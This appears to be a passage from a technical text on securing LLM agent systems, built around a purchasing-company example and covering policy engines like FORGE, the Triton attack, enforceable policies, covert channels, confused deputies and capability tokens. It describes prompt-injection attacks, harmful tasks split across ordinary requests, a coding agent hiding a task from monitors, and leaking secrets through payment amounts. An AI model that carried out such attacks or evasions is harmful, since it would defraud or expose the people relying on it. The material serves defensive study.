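A policy engine applies fixed rules in ordinary code, as the payment gateway does. Operating-system isolation ranks higher because the agent's program runs under the operating system's control and cannot easily bypass it. Proper restrictions on an agent's network connections forced NVIDIA's team to work through the agent itself, which was slower and less reliable. The team could often still extract passwords and access keys through the chat window, because the model could read them and the restrictions covered only the network.

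Operating-system rules are too coarse to be enough on their own. They can stop the payment agent from connecting to the bank, but they cannot distinguish a $300 payment from a $3,000 one, as the gateway's own code can. The company therefore needs both. The operating system ensures that only the gateway can reach the bank, and the gateway's code controls which payments it makes. Jing and colleagues see recent designs for LLM agents moving towards boundaries that the surrounding system enforces.

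Hardware guards can be even coarser. A one-way network link, for example, lets data out of a protected system but none in, regardless of what the data means. Some chips also let other machines verify which software they are running. A wrong setting can defeat any of the last three guards in the table, so a carefully installed policy engine may protect the company better than a neglected hardware switch.

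The ranking measures resistance to an attacker, not good judgement. A language model might flag $940 as absurd for an ordinary monitor even without a rule about monitors. The company can use that judgement safely by letting the model refuse payments but never approve one that the gateway would reject. The gateway's limits still apply if an attacker misleads the model into approving everything, though misleading it into refusing everything would stop the company from buying monitors that week.

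### Influence without modification

Suppose the company replaces the gateway's two rules with a language model and asks it whether each purchase looks reasonable. The model runs on a locked-down server that no agent can change. To decide, it reads the supplier's quote, which contains a sentence written to make the purchase look like an urgent order that the finance director has already approved. The model allows the payment, even though no file on the server has been changed.

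This is why premise 2 has to include the facts on which a guard decides. All guards respond to what attackers send them, and even the original gateway treats requests for $300 and $3,000 differently. But an attacker can influence that gateway only through the payee and the amount, and nothing he adds to the payment's description changes the outcome. With a language model, any word in the quote might matter, and no reviewer can list all the texts that would produce an approval. The model therefore fails the requirement to be evaluable, and without the evidence an evaluation would provide, the company has no good grounds for relying on it.

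Showing the model less of the attacker's text would help. If the model receives only the product category, the price and the company's past purchases, the supplier has little text to mislead it with. But the model would then miss any warning sign that appeared only in the text of the quote.

A policy engine can have the same weakness if its rules call a model. Palumbo and colleagues use a policy language whose rules can consult a classifier (a model that sorts text into categories), and they describe this as a deliberate design choice. A rule such as "block any email that the classifier considers confidential" is only as reliable as the classifier, even though ordinary code does the blocking.

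### A policy engine for LLM agents

The payment gateway checks one request at a time, but some policies depend on what an agent has already read. For example, an email summarising a public document may be harmless, but a serious leak if the agent has also opened a secret file. Palumbo and colleagues built a system called FORGE to enforce such policies across several agents.

FORGE wraps the functions that common agent frameworks use to carry out tool calls, along with two widely used libraries for sending web requests. When an agent attempts an action, the wrapper suspends it and queries a separate monitor, which either releases the action or blocks it and returns an explanation. The agent can use the explanation to try something else. The agent's model needs no changes and doesn't have to recognise the attack.

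FORGE records events in a graph so that it can judge an action by its history. Each message, tool call and tool result is a point in the graph, and an arrow runs from one event to another if the first may have influenced the second. A model's output gets an arrow from every message the model was given, because nobody can tell which of them affected it. Extra arrows make the system block too much, but a missing arrow could hide an attacker's influence. The monitor therefore waits until the graph contains everything that led to an action before deciding whether to allow it.

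Policies are rules in Datalog, a language that derives new facts from known ones. One rule defines an event as tainted if it is untrusted input or depends on a tainted event. Because this rule refers to itself, taint passes along a chain of events of any length and from one agent to another. A similar rule tracks secrets, and a third denies any message to an outsider that is tainted and carries a secret. On a finite set of facts, the rules always produce one answer. If one rule allows an action and another denies it, FORGE denies it. If no rule applies, FORGE uses the default that the owner has chosen.

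Provenance (the record of what influenced what) needs careful use in the purchasing system. The supplier's page influences the web reader's message, which influences the analysts' prices, the manager's decision and the payment request, so under the rules every purchase is tainted. Blocking all tainted payments would stop the attack, but it would also stop the company from buying anything. A workable rule has to be narrower. For instance, it could require that the payee be on the approved list and that the product match the employee's original request.

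FORGE's guarantee holds under two conditions. The first, complete mediation, is that the monitor intercepts every relevant action before it takes effect (premise 1). The second, faithful observation, is that the monitor receives an accurate account of events, how they are connected and who is behind them (the factual part of premise 2). The policy engine checks each agent's credentials itself, so a compromised agent cannot pass as an administrator just by claiming to be one.

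The remaining parts of premise 2 come from the threat model, in which Palumbo and colleagues trust FORGE's own components and exclude any policy that would let agents modify the rules or the running processes. That exclusion matters because the wrappers run inside the agent's own program. The guarantee does not cover code that avoids the wrappers by opening a network connection at a lower level. It also does not cover some cases in which one operation starts several others at the same time, because the graph may then be incomplete. A company whose agents can run arbitrary code would want the operating system to block every connection that bypasses the monitor.

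An owner can write a policy in English and have a language model translate it into Datalog, but the translation may omit or add a condition. FORGE will then enforce the wrong rule, so somebody has to check the translation before the system starts.

In one experiment, an agent had to summarise a document that contained instructions to send secret merger plans to an outside address. When only a prompt forbade such leaks, the agent sent the plans in all five trials. With FORGE, it never sent them under any of three policy settings, and it still completed a harmless version of the task every time. Five trials is a small sample, but the result fits FORGE's design, which blocks the email however the model responds to the instructions.

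Another experiment used a multi-agent system that looks for links between drugs and health problems. Each agent was supposed to get a supervisor's approval before consulting a US government database of drug labels. Across 15 runs without FORGE, the agents consulted it 40 times without approval. With FORGE, they never did so. They gave the right answer in all 15 runs both with and without FORGE. FORGE increased the average run time from 59 to 67 seconds, partly because agents had to go back for approval after a refusal.

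The most informative test used AgentDojo, the set of injection tests that Muruaga also used. Palumbo and colleagues ran 949 attacks and 97 ordinary tasks five times for each configuration, with GPT-4o as the agent's model. In the runs reported below, the software also repeated the user's original request to the agent after each batch of tool results, which is itself a simple defence.

| Configuration | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed under attack |
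|---|---|---|---|
| **Repeated request only** | 14.1% | 83.7% | 72.5% |
| **With a filter on tools** | 3.1% | 73.4% | 69.5% |
| **With FORGE, strict policy** | 0.6% | 33.2% | 34.4% |
| **With FORGE, narrower policy** | 0.9% | 62.5% | 63.8% |

The strict policy blocks any consequential action once the agent has seen untrusted content, so the agent fails two tasks in three. The narrower policy checks whether the user requested the action and whether its target came from an acceptable source. It is nearly as secure and almost twice as useful, though it still lowers success on ordinary tasks by about 21 percentage points. The filter lets a model choose in advance, from the user's request, which tools the agent may use. It prevents most of the attacks and lowers success on ordinary tasks by about half as much as the narrower policy does.

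The remaining 0.9% is consistent with the guarantee. AgentDojo counts some attacks as successful when the agent only attempts the forbidden action. Without the attempts that FORGE blocked, the rate is 0.2%, and those cases involved the agent's final written answer, which FORGE did not check in this test. An attacker who can make an agent tell its user something false may not need a tool call. The test also used a standard set of attacks. An attacker who knew the policy would look for harmful actions that it allows, and these figures are weak evidence of how often that search would succeed.

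### Triton

FORGE's threat model assumes that the guard is out of the attacker's reach. In 2017, attackers reached the safety system of a petrochemical plant in the Middle East, whose operators had reason to make a similar assumption.

Such a plant has ordinary controllers that run the process and a separate safety instrumented system that monitors for dangerous conditions. If pressure or temperature rises too far, the safety system shuts down the equipment, whatever the ordinary controllers are doing. Like the payment gateway, the safety system is a guard.

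According to the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022), attackers installed the Triton malware on the plant's safety controllers and gained complete remote control of the safety system. US prosecutors charged an employee of a Russian defence ministry institute and allege that the attackers wanted the safety system to operate unsafely while appearing normal (U.S. Department of Justice, *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns*).

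Either of two safeguards could have stopped a remote attacker from installing the malware. The safety system was supposed to be on an isolated network, and each controller had a physical key switch that blocked changes to its program unless someone turned it to "program". According to *Schneider Electric Triconex Tricon (Update B)*, an advisory from ICS-CERT, the US government's team for industrial systems, the malware needed both access to the safety network and a key in that position.

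Neither was in place. Automation World's *Cyber Attack Hits Safety System in Critical Infrastructure* reported that the plant had connected its safety system to the operations network against recommended practice. The attackers moved from the office network through the plant's network to the controllers. *TRISIS Malware* (2017), by the security firm Dragos, also found that the key had been in "program" while the plant was running. According to Dragos, plants make such connections because sharing a network saves wiring and support costs, and because managers want the safety system's data for other purposes. An operator may not know about every connection.

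Chemical Facility Security News (2018) quotes an official analysis which found that the malware, once installed, gave the attacker control whatever the position of the key switch, so turning the key back to "run" would not have ended that control. The switch protected the controller only if nobody had ever left it in the wrong position while an attacker could reach the network.

Accounts differ on how far the equipment was at fault. Dragos wrote in 2017 that the malware exploited no inherent vulnerability in the manufacturer's products, whereas the FBI says the manufacturer released a new version in 2018 that fixed a vulnerability. Either way, the plant had lost the separation its safety case depended on.

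The controllers also had redundancy, but it did not help. Each contained three processors that ran the same program and voted on every output. If one disagreed with the other two, the controller took it out of service. This protects well against a random electrical fault, but not against an attacker who replaces the program that all three run. Four analysts running on one model can all report the attacker's price for much the same reason.

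Bugs in the malware led several controllers to detect an anomaly and put the plant into a safe state, and investigators found the intruders while looking into the shutdown. The safety system's automatic shutdown still worked, but only because the attackers had made a mistake.

Without that mistake, the plant might have run for a long time with a compromised guard. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2017) relayed ICS-CERT's observation that a degraded safety system doesn't make a correctly working process misbehave. Serious damage would need a second failure or a second attack, on the process itself. The payment gateway could also fail without anyone noticing. If someone switched off its payee check, honest agents would keep paying the right suppliers and the accounts would look normal. The company should send the gateway a few payments each week that it ought to refuse, to check that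 it still does.

### Who may change the guard

Engineers put a key switch on the controllers because they sometimes need to reprogram them. The payment gateway will also need changes when the company finds new suppliers or someone discovers a bug. A guard that nobody can update will slowly become useless, but an attacker can try to gain the access of anyone allowed to update it.

The objection is sound against any claim that a guard is unalterable, but Premise 2 is only that no compromised agent can alter it. The company can therefore allow updates as long as the agents have no part in making them. The people, accounts and machines that make the updates are then part of the trusted base, and the premise fails if an attacker takes over any of them.

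A common mistake is to build in emergency access that can override the guard. Dragos reports that safety controllers of the time typically came with two built-in accounts that the owner could not remove, so that someone could always regain control in a crisis. An analyst of moderate skill could find and use these accounts. The manufacturer removed them from newer models and required each side of a connection to prove its identity with a digital certificate.

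The simplest precaution is to give the gateway its own administrators, with accounts and computers that no agent can use. The company might also require two of them to approve each change, so that one stolen password isn't enough. This arrangement fails if the administrators let a coding agent maintain the gateway's software. The company has then unintentionally added an LLM agent to its trusted base, and if that agent is compromised, it can rewrite the gateway's rules.

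Digital signatures protect a change on its way to the guard. An administrator signs the new payee list with a secret key, and the gateway rejects any list without a valid signature. An attacker who controls the network or storage in between can then delay the update but can't rewrite it. The gateway should also check the version number, because an attacker might resend an old list that was validly signed. A valid signature shows which key approved the change and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the change was wise or that the key's rightful owner signed it.

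A physical switch requires somebody to be present, which rules out an attacker who works entirely over the network. It protects less the longer it is left unlocked. An attacker could alter the gateway during only 12 hours a year if the company unlocks it for one hour a month, but during all 8,760 if an engineer leaves the key in place for convenience. The FBI recommends auditing the keys regularly and showing operators an alarm whenever a controller is in "program" mode. Dragos describes having engineers walk to a protected workstation to change the safety program, and considers the inconvenience tolerable because such changes are rare.

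That reasoning suits the gateway's code and its $1,000 limit, which may stay the same for years. It suits the list of payees less well, because the company may need to add a supplier every week. A sensible design would put the code and the limit behind a physical switch and let an employee approve new payees with a signature. An agent could propose the payees, but if the employee relies on the web reader's summary, the attacker can influence the decision without tampering with the gateway. The employee should therefore confirm the supplier's bank details through a channel that the agents don't control.

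## What an intact guard can and cannot prevent

Suppose the company has taken all these precautions, so no money can leave except through the gateway, no agent can change the gateway's rules, and every supplier on the list has the right bank details. An attacker who controls the payment agent requests ten payments of $900 to a listed supplier who is working with him. Each payment goes to an approved payee and is below $1,000, so the gateway allows all ten, and the company loses $9,000. The gateway enforced its rules correctly, but premise 3 was false because the policy did not forbid this harm.

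The company can write a better rule against repeated payments, but some other harms would require a rule that no guard could enforce by watching actions and stopping them.

### "Never" and "eventually"

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) analyzes what a guard can enforce if it only watches a program run and stops it before a forbidden step. Reference monitors, firewalls and most protection built into operating systems work this way. Such a guard has a record of what the program has done and is about to do, but no information about what it will do later or would have done with different inputs.

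The guard therefore has to judge each run by itself. It must stop a run as soon as the steps so far break the policy, even if later steps would have corrected the violation, because those steps may never come. It can also enforce only policies whose violations always show up after a finite number of steps. Computer scientists call a policy that fits these limits a safety property. Formally, every run that breaks the policy must contain some step *i* such that no run with the same first *i* steps complies. "No single payment above $1,000" is a safety property because nothing after a $3,000 payment can undo the breach.

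A liveness property requires that something eventually happens, such as the company eventually paying every approved order. The payment agent could still pay after any delay, so the guard never reaches a step at which the policy is definitely broken. Schneider gives the example of a seller who has taken a customer's money. A guard can stop the seller from doing anything else before providing the service, but the seller can simply do nothing.

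Adding a deadline does not fully solve this problem. "Pay within 30 days" is a safety property, because a breach is certain once day 30 has passed, but a guard cannot enforce it by stopping the payment agent, since the clock keeps running. Schneider concludes that a guard of this kind cannot enforce a time limit in seconds, though it can enforce one counted in program steps, because it can prevent the program from taking any more. The gateway could still raise an alarm about a late payment, which would help if somebody else is able to pay.

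### Guards that hold back and insert actions

A guard can do more if it can change what an agent does. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), studied guards that can suppress an agent's action or insert one of their own, which they modeled mathematically as edit automata. Such a guard can hold back an agent's actions while letting the agent believe they have succeeded, then release the whole sequence once it is legal. Databases use a similar method to make a group of changes take effect together or not at all.

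Ligatti and colleagues require such a guard to be sound, meaning that the resulting actions always obey the policy, and transparent, meaning that it does not alter the effect of a run that already obeyed it. One of their examples is the rule that any run that does anything must eventually perform an audit. Suppose the payment agent pays first and writes the audit entry afterwards. A guard that can only stop the agent has to block this legal run or risk the entry never coming. An edit automaton holds the payment until the agent writes the entry and then releases both. (The company could get much the same protection from an ordinary gateway by requiring the entry first, which is a stricter rule but hardly a burdensome one.)

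Ligatti and colleagues prove that edit automata can enforce any policy in a class they call infinite renewal properties, as long as a computer can check the policy and doing nothing is legal. Under such a policy, an endless run is legal exactly when it passes through infinitely many points at which everything so far is legal. The class includes every safety property and some liveness properties, but not the rule that every order must eventually be closed. If the company always opens a new order before closing the previous one, it may eventually close every order even though at least one is always open, so a guard that waits until none is open would hold everything back forever.

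Some actions cannot be held back or inserted. A guard cannot fake sending an email if the agent needs the reply, and it cannot unsend a real one. It also cannot insert a payment that requires a secret key it doesn't have. The table applies these limits to the purchasing system.

| Policy | Guard that can only stop actions | Guard that can also hold back and insert them |
|---|---|---|
| **No single payment exceeds $1,000** | Yes | Yes |
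| **Every payment eventually has an audit entry** | Only by requiring the entry first | Yes |
| **Every request gets an answer within an hour** | No | Only if the guard can write an acceptable answer itself |
| **Every employee who needs a monitor eventually gets one** | No | No |

### Keeping a running total

The ten payments of $900 are an easier problem. "Never pay one supplier more than $2,000 in a week" is a safety property, which the gateway can enforce if it remembers earlier payments. Basin et al. (2012) likewise count access rules that depend on past actions as enforceable by such a guard.

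The gateway allows a new payment only if it is at most $1,000 and brings the total paid to the supplier that week to no more than $2,000. The first two payments bring the total to $1,800. The third would raise it to $2,700, so the gateway blocks it, and the attacker gets $1,800 instead of $9,000.

The gateway should apply the $2,000 limit to any seven consecutive days. If the total resets at midnight on Sunday, an attacker can take $2,000 just before midnight and another $2,000 just after. An attacker who works with three listed suppliers gets the allowance three times unless there is also a combined limit for all suppliers. The running total only limits how fast the company loses money. An attacker who takes $2,000 every week gets $104,000 in a year unless someone notices the loss.

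Now suppose the company expands to five payment agents, each with its own gateway and its own running total. The attacker sends two payments of $900 through each. Every gateway records $1,800, all ten payments pass, and the company loses $9,000 again. Schneider shows that several separate guards enforce only the conjunction of their policies, so an action is legal if it breaks none of their individual rules. The five rules here allow 5 × $2,000 = $10,000 a week. Schneider recommends separate guards when each policy concerns events on a single machine, because each machine then has to trust only its own guard, but a company-wide spending limit concerns payments across all five gateways.

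The company could divide the limit and give each gateway $400 a week. The total would then stay within $2,000, but no gateway could approve a $900 purchase, even in a week when the company bought nothing else. Alternatively, all five gateways could use one shared ledger. That ledger becomes part of the trusted computing base, and purchasing stops whenever it fails. The ledger must reserve the money as it checks the total. Otherwise, two gateways could both read a total of $1,100, both approve $900, and bring the total to $2,900.

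### Harm assembled from permitted steps

A running total works because each payment adds a known amount to the harm, but many attacks have no such amounts to add up. *AGATE* (2026) describes compositional attacks, which spread a harmful effect over operations such as reading a file, changing a setting and forwarding a message. Each operation can be legitimate, and whether they do harm together depends on their order, their details and who authorised them. A guard that checks tool calls one at a time will miss such an attack. *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (2026) reports this failure in AgentSpec, which compares each call with hand-written rules.

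If the company foresees a harmful combination of actions, it can write a rule that takes an agent's earlier actions into account. One of Schneider's examples forbids an agent to send messages after reading a file. He warns that the author of such a rule has to identify every way of reading a file or sending a message, including obscure ones. *AGATE* adds that a guard placed at the tool call may be unable to observe what the called program does next.

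Researchers have tried to train models to recognise dangerous combinations that nobody has foreseen. In *Reassembling Distributed Risk*, the attacker writes all the user's messages in a long conversation with one agent. He knows which tools the agent has and can watch how it responds, but he cannot tamper with the defence. He divides a harmful task into requests that each look ordinary. For example, he might ask the agent to list some folders and later to delete everything on the list.

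The defence, ReDiR, relies on a model recognising a harmful task more easily when it is stated openly. The researchers gave a model the hidden goal of each conversation in plain words and kept its safe responses, which ended the task. They then trained a small addition to the same model. Before each action, the addition condenses the whole conversation into eight vectors (lists of numbers) and feeds them to the model along with the text. Training pushes the model to respond to the scattered requests as it did to the openly stated goal, and penalises changes to its behaviour in harmless conversations.

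The researchers used 55 harmful file-handling tasks for training and evaluated the defence on a benchmark of 365 tasks that included those 55. They compared it with MAGE, in which a second model records possible dangers and assesses each action before the agent takes it.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded without a defence | With MAGE | With ReDiR |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3.5-9B** | 62.2% | 29.4% | 5.5% |
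| **Ministral-3-8B** | 48.2% | 20.3% | 0.0% |
| **Gemma-4-E4B** | 65.8% | 34.2% | 7.9% |

Overlap with the training tasks does not explain the result, because attacks against ReDiR succeeded at most 6.8% of the time on the 295 tasks with other kinds of tools. The agents deliberately stopped in 83% to 99% of all the harmful tasks, so they weren't just failing by accident. ReDiR refused none of 50 harmless tasks, although a sample of that size can't rule out a true refusal rate of about 6%.

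ReDiR did less well against attacks it had not trained on. On AgentDojo, where the hostile text comes from tool results instead of the user, it reduced the attack success rate on the Qwen model only from 20.7% to 13.1%. The researchers also tested an attacker who knew about the defence and added up to eight harmless requests to dilute the evidence. This attacker succeeded in 7% to 10% of 30 tasks, but the tactic was simple and a determined attacker would try others.

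ReDiR works by influencing a language model, so its protection is like that of trained refusals rather than that of the gateway. It also needs the whole conversation, but an attacker on the purchasing system could give each part of a task to a different agent.

Collecting all the messages in one place might not be enough either. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) cites an experiment in which a coding agent spread a hidden task over several proposed changes to a program. Monitors that were only given more of the history missed it, while the one that caught it kept a running record of suspicious signs, much as the gateway keeps a running total.

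### Why leaks are harder to stop

An attacker may want the company's information instead of its money. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how a customer could use someone else's program without it leaking the customer's data to the program's owner. He described three kinds of channel for such leaks. Storage channels include files that the owner can read later. Legitimate channels, such as the customer's bill, have a proper purpose but can hide extra information. Covert channels, such as the program's load on a shared computer, were not intended for communication. Forbidding the program to call any other program would close all three, but Lampson considered this impractical.

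Payments are a legitimate channel of this kind. The gateway accepts any amount from $0.01 to $1,000.00, which gives the payment agent 100,000 amounts to choose from. By choosing the amount, the agent can send the supplier up to log₂ 100,000, or about 16.6 bits, per payment, so it can reveal a 128-bit encryption key in eight payments without breaking a rule.

Lampson's remedy, masking, lets the customer determine what goes into the channel. He compared it with companies' existing purchase orders, where the buyer works out the bill from published prices. The gateway could likewise pay only the exact amount on an employee-approved order. If masking is impractical, the company can limit the channel's capacity. Accepting only multiples of $10 would leave 100 possible amounts, or about 6.6 bits per payment, though the payment agent could still signal through the timing of its payments.

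*Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) gives a precise definition of the absence of leaks, called noninterference. A group *G* does not interfere with an observer if nothing the group does changes what the observer sees. Formally, for every sequence of commands *w*, the observer sees the same output after *w* as after *p*(*w*), which is *w* with the group's commands removed.

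A guard cannot tell from one run whether an agent's actions depend on a secret. Suppose an honest payment agent always pays $300 for a computer monitor, while a hijacked one pays $300 if a secret bit is 0 and $301 if it is 1. When the bit is 0, both agents pay $300 and their runs are identical. To tell them apart, the guard would have to know what each would have paid if the bit had been 1.

*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) introduced that name for policies that apply to a whole set of possible runs. Forbidding more runs can never break a safety property, but it can break some hyperproperties by creating a leak. If the gateway started refusing payments whenever the company's bank balance was low, the supplier could learn something about the balance from each refusal. Checking or monitoring hyperproperties requires comparing several runs, and *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*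 (Finkbeiner, 2025) surveys methods for doing this.

A guard limited to one run can still block leaks by enforcing a stricter policy, such as FORGE's rules on secrets, but this policy also blocks some harmless messages.

Even noninterference, as Goguen and Meseguer define it, doesn't cover secrets that someone infers from information he is allowed to have. Suppose the company has a secret maximum price for a monitor, somewhere between $0 and $1,000, and accepts any quote below it. The supplier learns from each answer whether the maximum is above or below his quote. If he halves the remaining range with each quote, he can find the maximum to within a dollar after ten answers. The company can hardly buy anything without answering quotes.

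### Harm without a forbidden action

A compromised analyst can do damage just by giving bad advice. Lampson wrote that a program "may not perform as advertised" and knew of no general technical remedy except certifying the program. But he noted that bad output, unlike a leak, leaves the customer with evidence. A $940 monitor will appear in the accounts, while a stolen encryption key may leave no trace.

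A guard can sometimes catch a bad decision by checking whether it fits the evidence behind it. *HARP* (2026) describes IntegrityGuard, which blocks a final decision that contradicts the specialist agents' findings. It would stop a hijacked manager from paying $940 after four analysts had recommended $300. However, if a false quote had led all four to recommend $940, IntegrityGuard would not block the payment, because the decision would match their findings.

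The agents can also refuse to work. A guard can't make them buy a monitor, for the reason Schneider gives. The company needs a way to notice that the monitor has not arrived, and someone outside the system who can order one.

A hijacked agent can flood the gateway by sending requests faster than the gateway can check them. The company must then either refuse the unchecked requests, which lets the attacker halt all purchasing, or allow them, which breaks premise 1. Giving each agent a separate quota helps, because a hijacked web reader then cannot use up the payment agent's share.

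Human approvers are much easier to overwhelm. An employee who spends two minutes on each request can review 240 in an eight-hour day, so if an attacker submits 300, the employee must either fall behind or read less carefully. False alarms have the same effect, even when the attacker submits few requests. Suppose the agents take 2,000 actions a day, two of which are hostile, and a monitor catches both but also flags 5% of the harmless ones. The employee receives about 102 alarms, and only one in 51 is real. With a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, one in six would be real, but a monitor tuned to raise fewer alarms will usually miss more attacks. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* therefore treats the share of attacks caught at a chosen false-alarm rate as a key measure of a monitor.

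### The cost of a strict policy

Schneider points out that a guard enforcing a stricter safety property also enforces every weaker one. The company could therefore guarantee that it never pays a criminal by blocking all payments. Less extreme policies can also interfere with legitimate work. Palumbo and colleagues found that FORGE's strict policy made agents fail two-thirds of ordinary tasks.

Model-based defences face a similar trade-off. MAGE reduced successful AgentDojo attacks on the Qwen model from 20.7% to 1.2%, a far lower rate than ReDiR achieved, but the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 83.5% to 69.1%. *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* compares two defences against harm spread over several steps. A fixed set of safety guidelines reduced successful attacks from 84% to 55% and scored 91% for usefulness. The paper's own method,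 which reminds the agent of a danger when the conversation seems to be heading towards harm, reduced attacks to 25% but scored 85%. Losing six points of usefulness to stop another 30% of attacks seems worthwhile for an agent that can move money, but perhaps not for one that only drafts product descriptions.

The purchasing company has to choose where to set the weekly limit. Suppose it normally spends less than $1,500 a week with each supplier but needs $4,000 when several new employees start. A limit of $5,000 would never block the company's own orders, but it would let an attacker take two and a half times as much as a limit of $2,000. The company could set the limit at $2,000 and have an employee approve the occasional larger order. But if it reduced the limit to $200, nearly every order for a monitor would need approval, and an employee who approves such orders all day may well approve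 the attacker's too.

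## Limiting what a compromised agent can reach

The gateway's limits apply at the last step of a purchase, whichever agent caused the payment. The company can also intervene earlier by limiting what each agent can cause. This matters most for the web reader, because it reads text written by strangers. It has no permission to request payments, and the gateway would reject any request it sent. But it can report a false price to the manager, which can then tell the payment agent to pay, and the company loses the same money as if the web reader had paid.

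An agent's permissions are the things it may do itself, while its authority is everything it can bring about, directly or through others. Miller drew this distinction in *Robust Composition* (2006), a thesis on how programs that distrust one another can cooperate. An administrator can look up an agent's permissions in a list, but its authority also depends on how other agents respond to it. The web reader's authority, for example, includes whatever it can get the manager to do. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) similarly warns companies that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it is authorised to take there.

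### The confused deputy

Hardy described the best-known case of this problem in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). A compiler on a shared computer had permission to write to a system directory, where it kept its usage statistics. The same directory held the billing records. Customers could name a file for the compiler's debugging output, and when one customer gave the name of the billing file, the compiler overwrote the records with its output.

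The customer had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did. Nobody had tampered with the compiler, and the operating system's check worked as designed. The compiler was a confused deputy, a program that holds permissions for one purpose but is led by someone else to use them for another.

LLM agents can easily become confused deputies because they take requests in ordinary language. In an example from *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026), a user asks one agent to read out a new text message. The message contains an instruction to have a second agent, which manages the phone's settings, uninstall a program. The first agent can't uninstall anything itself, but it forwards the request to the second, which can. The security firm Trail of Bits calls such attacks "the confused deputy problem at scale" in *Hijacking multi-agent systems in your PajaMAS*.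 In the purchasing system, the web reader could use either the manager or the payment agent as a confused deputy.

### Least privilege

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) recommends the principle of least privilege, which is to give every program and user only the privileges its job requires. An access matrix is a table of these privileges, like the one a reference monitor checks. The matrix below adds a column for messages because messages also carry authority.

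| Agent | Supplier websites | Purchase history | Payment gateway | May send messages to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Web reader** | Read | None | None | Manager |
| **Analysts** | None | Read | None | Manager |
| **Manager** | None | None | None | All other agents |
| **Payment agent** | None | None | Request payments | Manager |

The web reader does not need to write to the payment agent, so the company loses nothing by removing that channel. But this achieves little by itself, since the web reader can still reach the payment agent through the manager.

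The company can gain more by restricting what the web reader can still send the manager. Trail of Bits gives the example of a weather assistant that remembers a user's preferred temperature scale. If its memory accepts only "Fahrenheit" or "Celsius", a hostile web page can change the scale but can't leave an instruction there. The web reader could likewise be limited to returning a supplier number and a price. It could still report a false price, but it could no longer send the manager free text. The manager would also miss any information that doesn't fit those two fields.

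Trail of Bits also recommends first asking whether a task needs several agents, because a fixed sequence of ordinary program steps is often enough.

### Capabilities and delegation

A system can store an access matrix by column, so that each resource has a list of the agents allowed to use it, or by row, so that each agent holds its own tokens. Such a token is a capability if it names a resource, lets its holder use that resource, and cannot be forged.

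Hardy's subtitle was "or why capabilities might have been invented". With capabilities, the customer would have had to give the compiler a token for the output file instead of the file's name. The customer had no token for the billing file, so he couldn't have made the compiler write to it. The compiler would have kept its own token for recording statistics.

Agents also need to pass on part of their access. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) introduced tokens called macaroons, which any holder can restrict further but nobody can loosen. They rely on HMAC, a function that computes a short tag from a key and a piece of text. Nobody can feasibly compute the right tag without the key, or work out the key from the tag.

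Suppose an employee approves order 52 for a monitor from supplier 17, at a price of up to $400. The gateway has a secret key *k* and computes:

- *s*₀ = HMAC(*k*, "order 52")
- *s*₁ = HMAC(*s*₀, "pay only supplier 17")
- *s*₂ = HMAC(*s*₁, "at most $400")

It gives the manager the order number, the two restrictions and *s*₂, but not *s*₀ or *s*₁. After the analysts agree on $300, the manager computes *s*₃ = HMAC(*s*₂, "at most $300") and passes the payment agent the longer list with *s*₃. When the payment agent requests a payment, the gateway repeats the calculation from *k*. It pays only if its result matches the tag and the payment meets every restriction. To remove the $300 restriction, the payment agent would need *s*₂, which it can't recover from *s*₃.

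If an attacker now hijacks the payment agent, he can pay supplier 17 up to $300. If he hijacks the manager, which still has *s*₂, he can pay supplier 17 up to $400. Without an approved order he can't pay anyone. The gateway's general rules alone would have let him pay any supplier on the list up to $1,000 per request.

Anyone who copies a macaroon can use it, unless a restriction ties it to a particular agent. The gateway also has to keep a record of which orders it has paid, because the tag would still be valid if someone submitted the token again.

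### Who can eventually obtain a right

If agents can pass rights to one another, the current access matrix doesn't show who will hold them later. The company may want to know whether the web reader could ever get the right to request payments.

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman studied the general form of this question in *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976). In their model, a system has a fixed set of commands. Each command checks the matrix for certain rights, then adds or removes rights, or creates or deletes rows and columns. They asked whether any sequence of commands could put a particular right in a cell that lacked it.

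They proved that this question is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can answer it correctly for every system of this kind. They did this by showing that the commands can imitate any computer program. The matrix stores the program's memory, each command carries out one step, and the right leaks exactly when the program stops. An algorithm that could always decide whether the right will leak could therefore decide whether any program will stop, which Turing had shown to be impossible.

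The company can still answer the question for its own system if the rules are simple enough. In the take-grant model, whose theory Lipton and Snyder developed in *A Linear Time Algorithm for Deciding Subject Security* (1977), agents and resources are points in a graph, and arrows show who holds which rights over what. There are four rules:

- **Take:** an agent with the "take" right over a point can copy any right held there.
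- **Grant:** an agent with the "grant" right over a point can give it any right that the agent holds.
- **Create:** an agent can create a new point and have any rights over it.
- **Remove:** an agent can give up its own rights.

Suppose everything in the graph except the resource is an agent. If all the agents cooperate, one can obtain a right that another holds exactly when a chain of take and grant arrows connects them, whichever way each arrow points. An algorithm can check for such a chain in time proportional to the size of the graph, so the method is called linear.

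Now suppose the company adds a maintenance agent that renews the payment agent's credentials, and the graph contains these arrows:

- The payment agent has the "pay" right over the gateway.
- The maintenance agent has "take" over the payment agent.
- The manager has "grant" over the maintenance agent and the web reader, so that it can give them access to supplier accounts.

No arrow leads from the maintenance agent to the manager, but the two can still get the payment right to the web reader:

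1. The maintenance agent takes "pay" from the payment agent.
2. The manager creates a shared folder, with take and grant rights over it.
3. The manager gives the maintenance agent the grant right over the folder.
4. The maintenance agent grants "pay" to the folder.
5. The manager takes "pay" from the folder.
6. The manager grants "pay" to the web reader.

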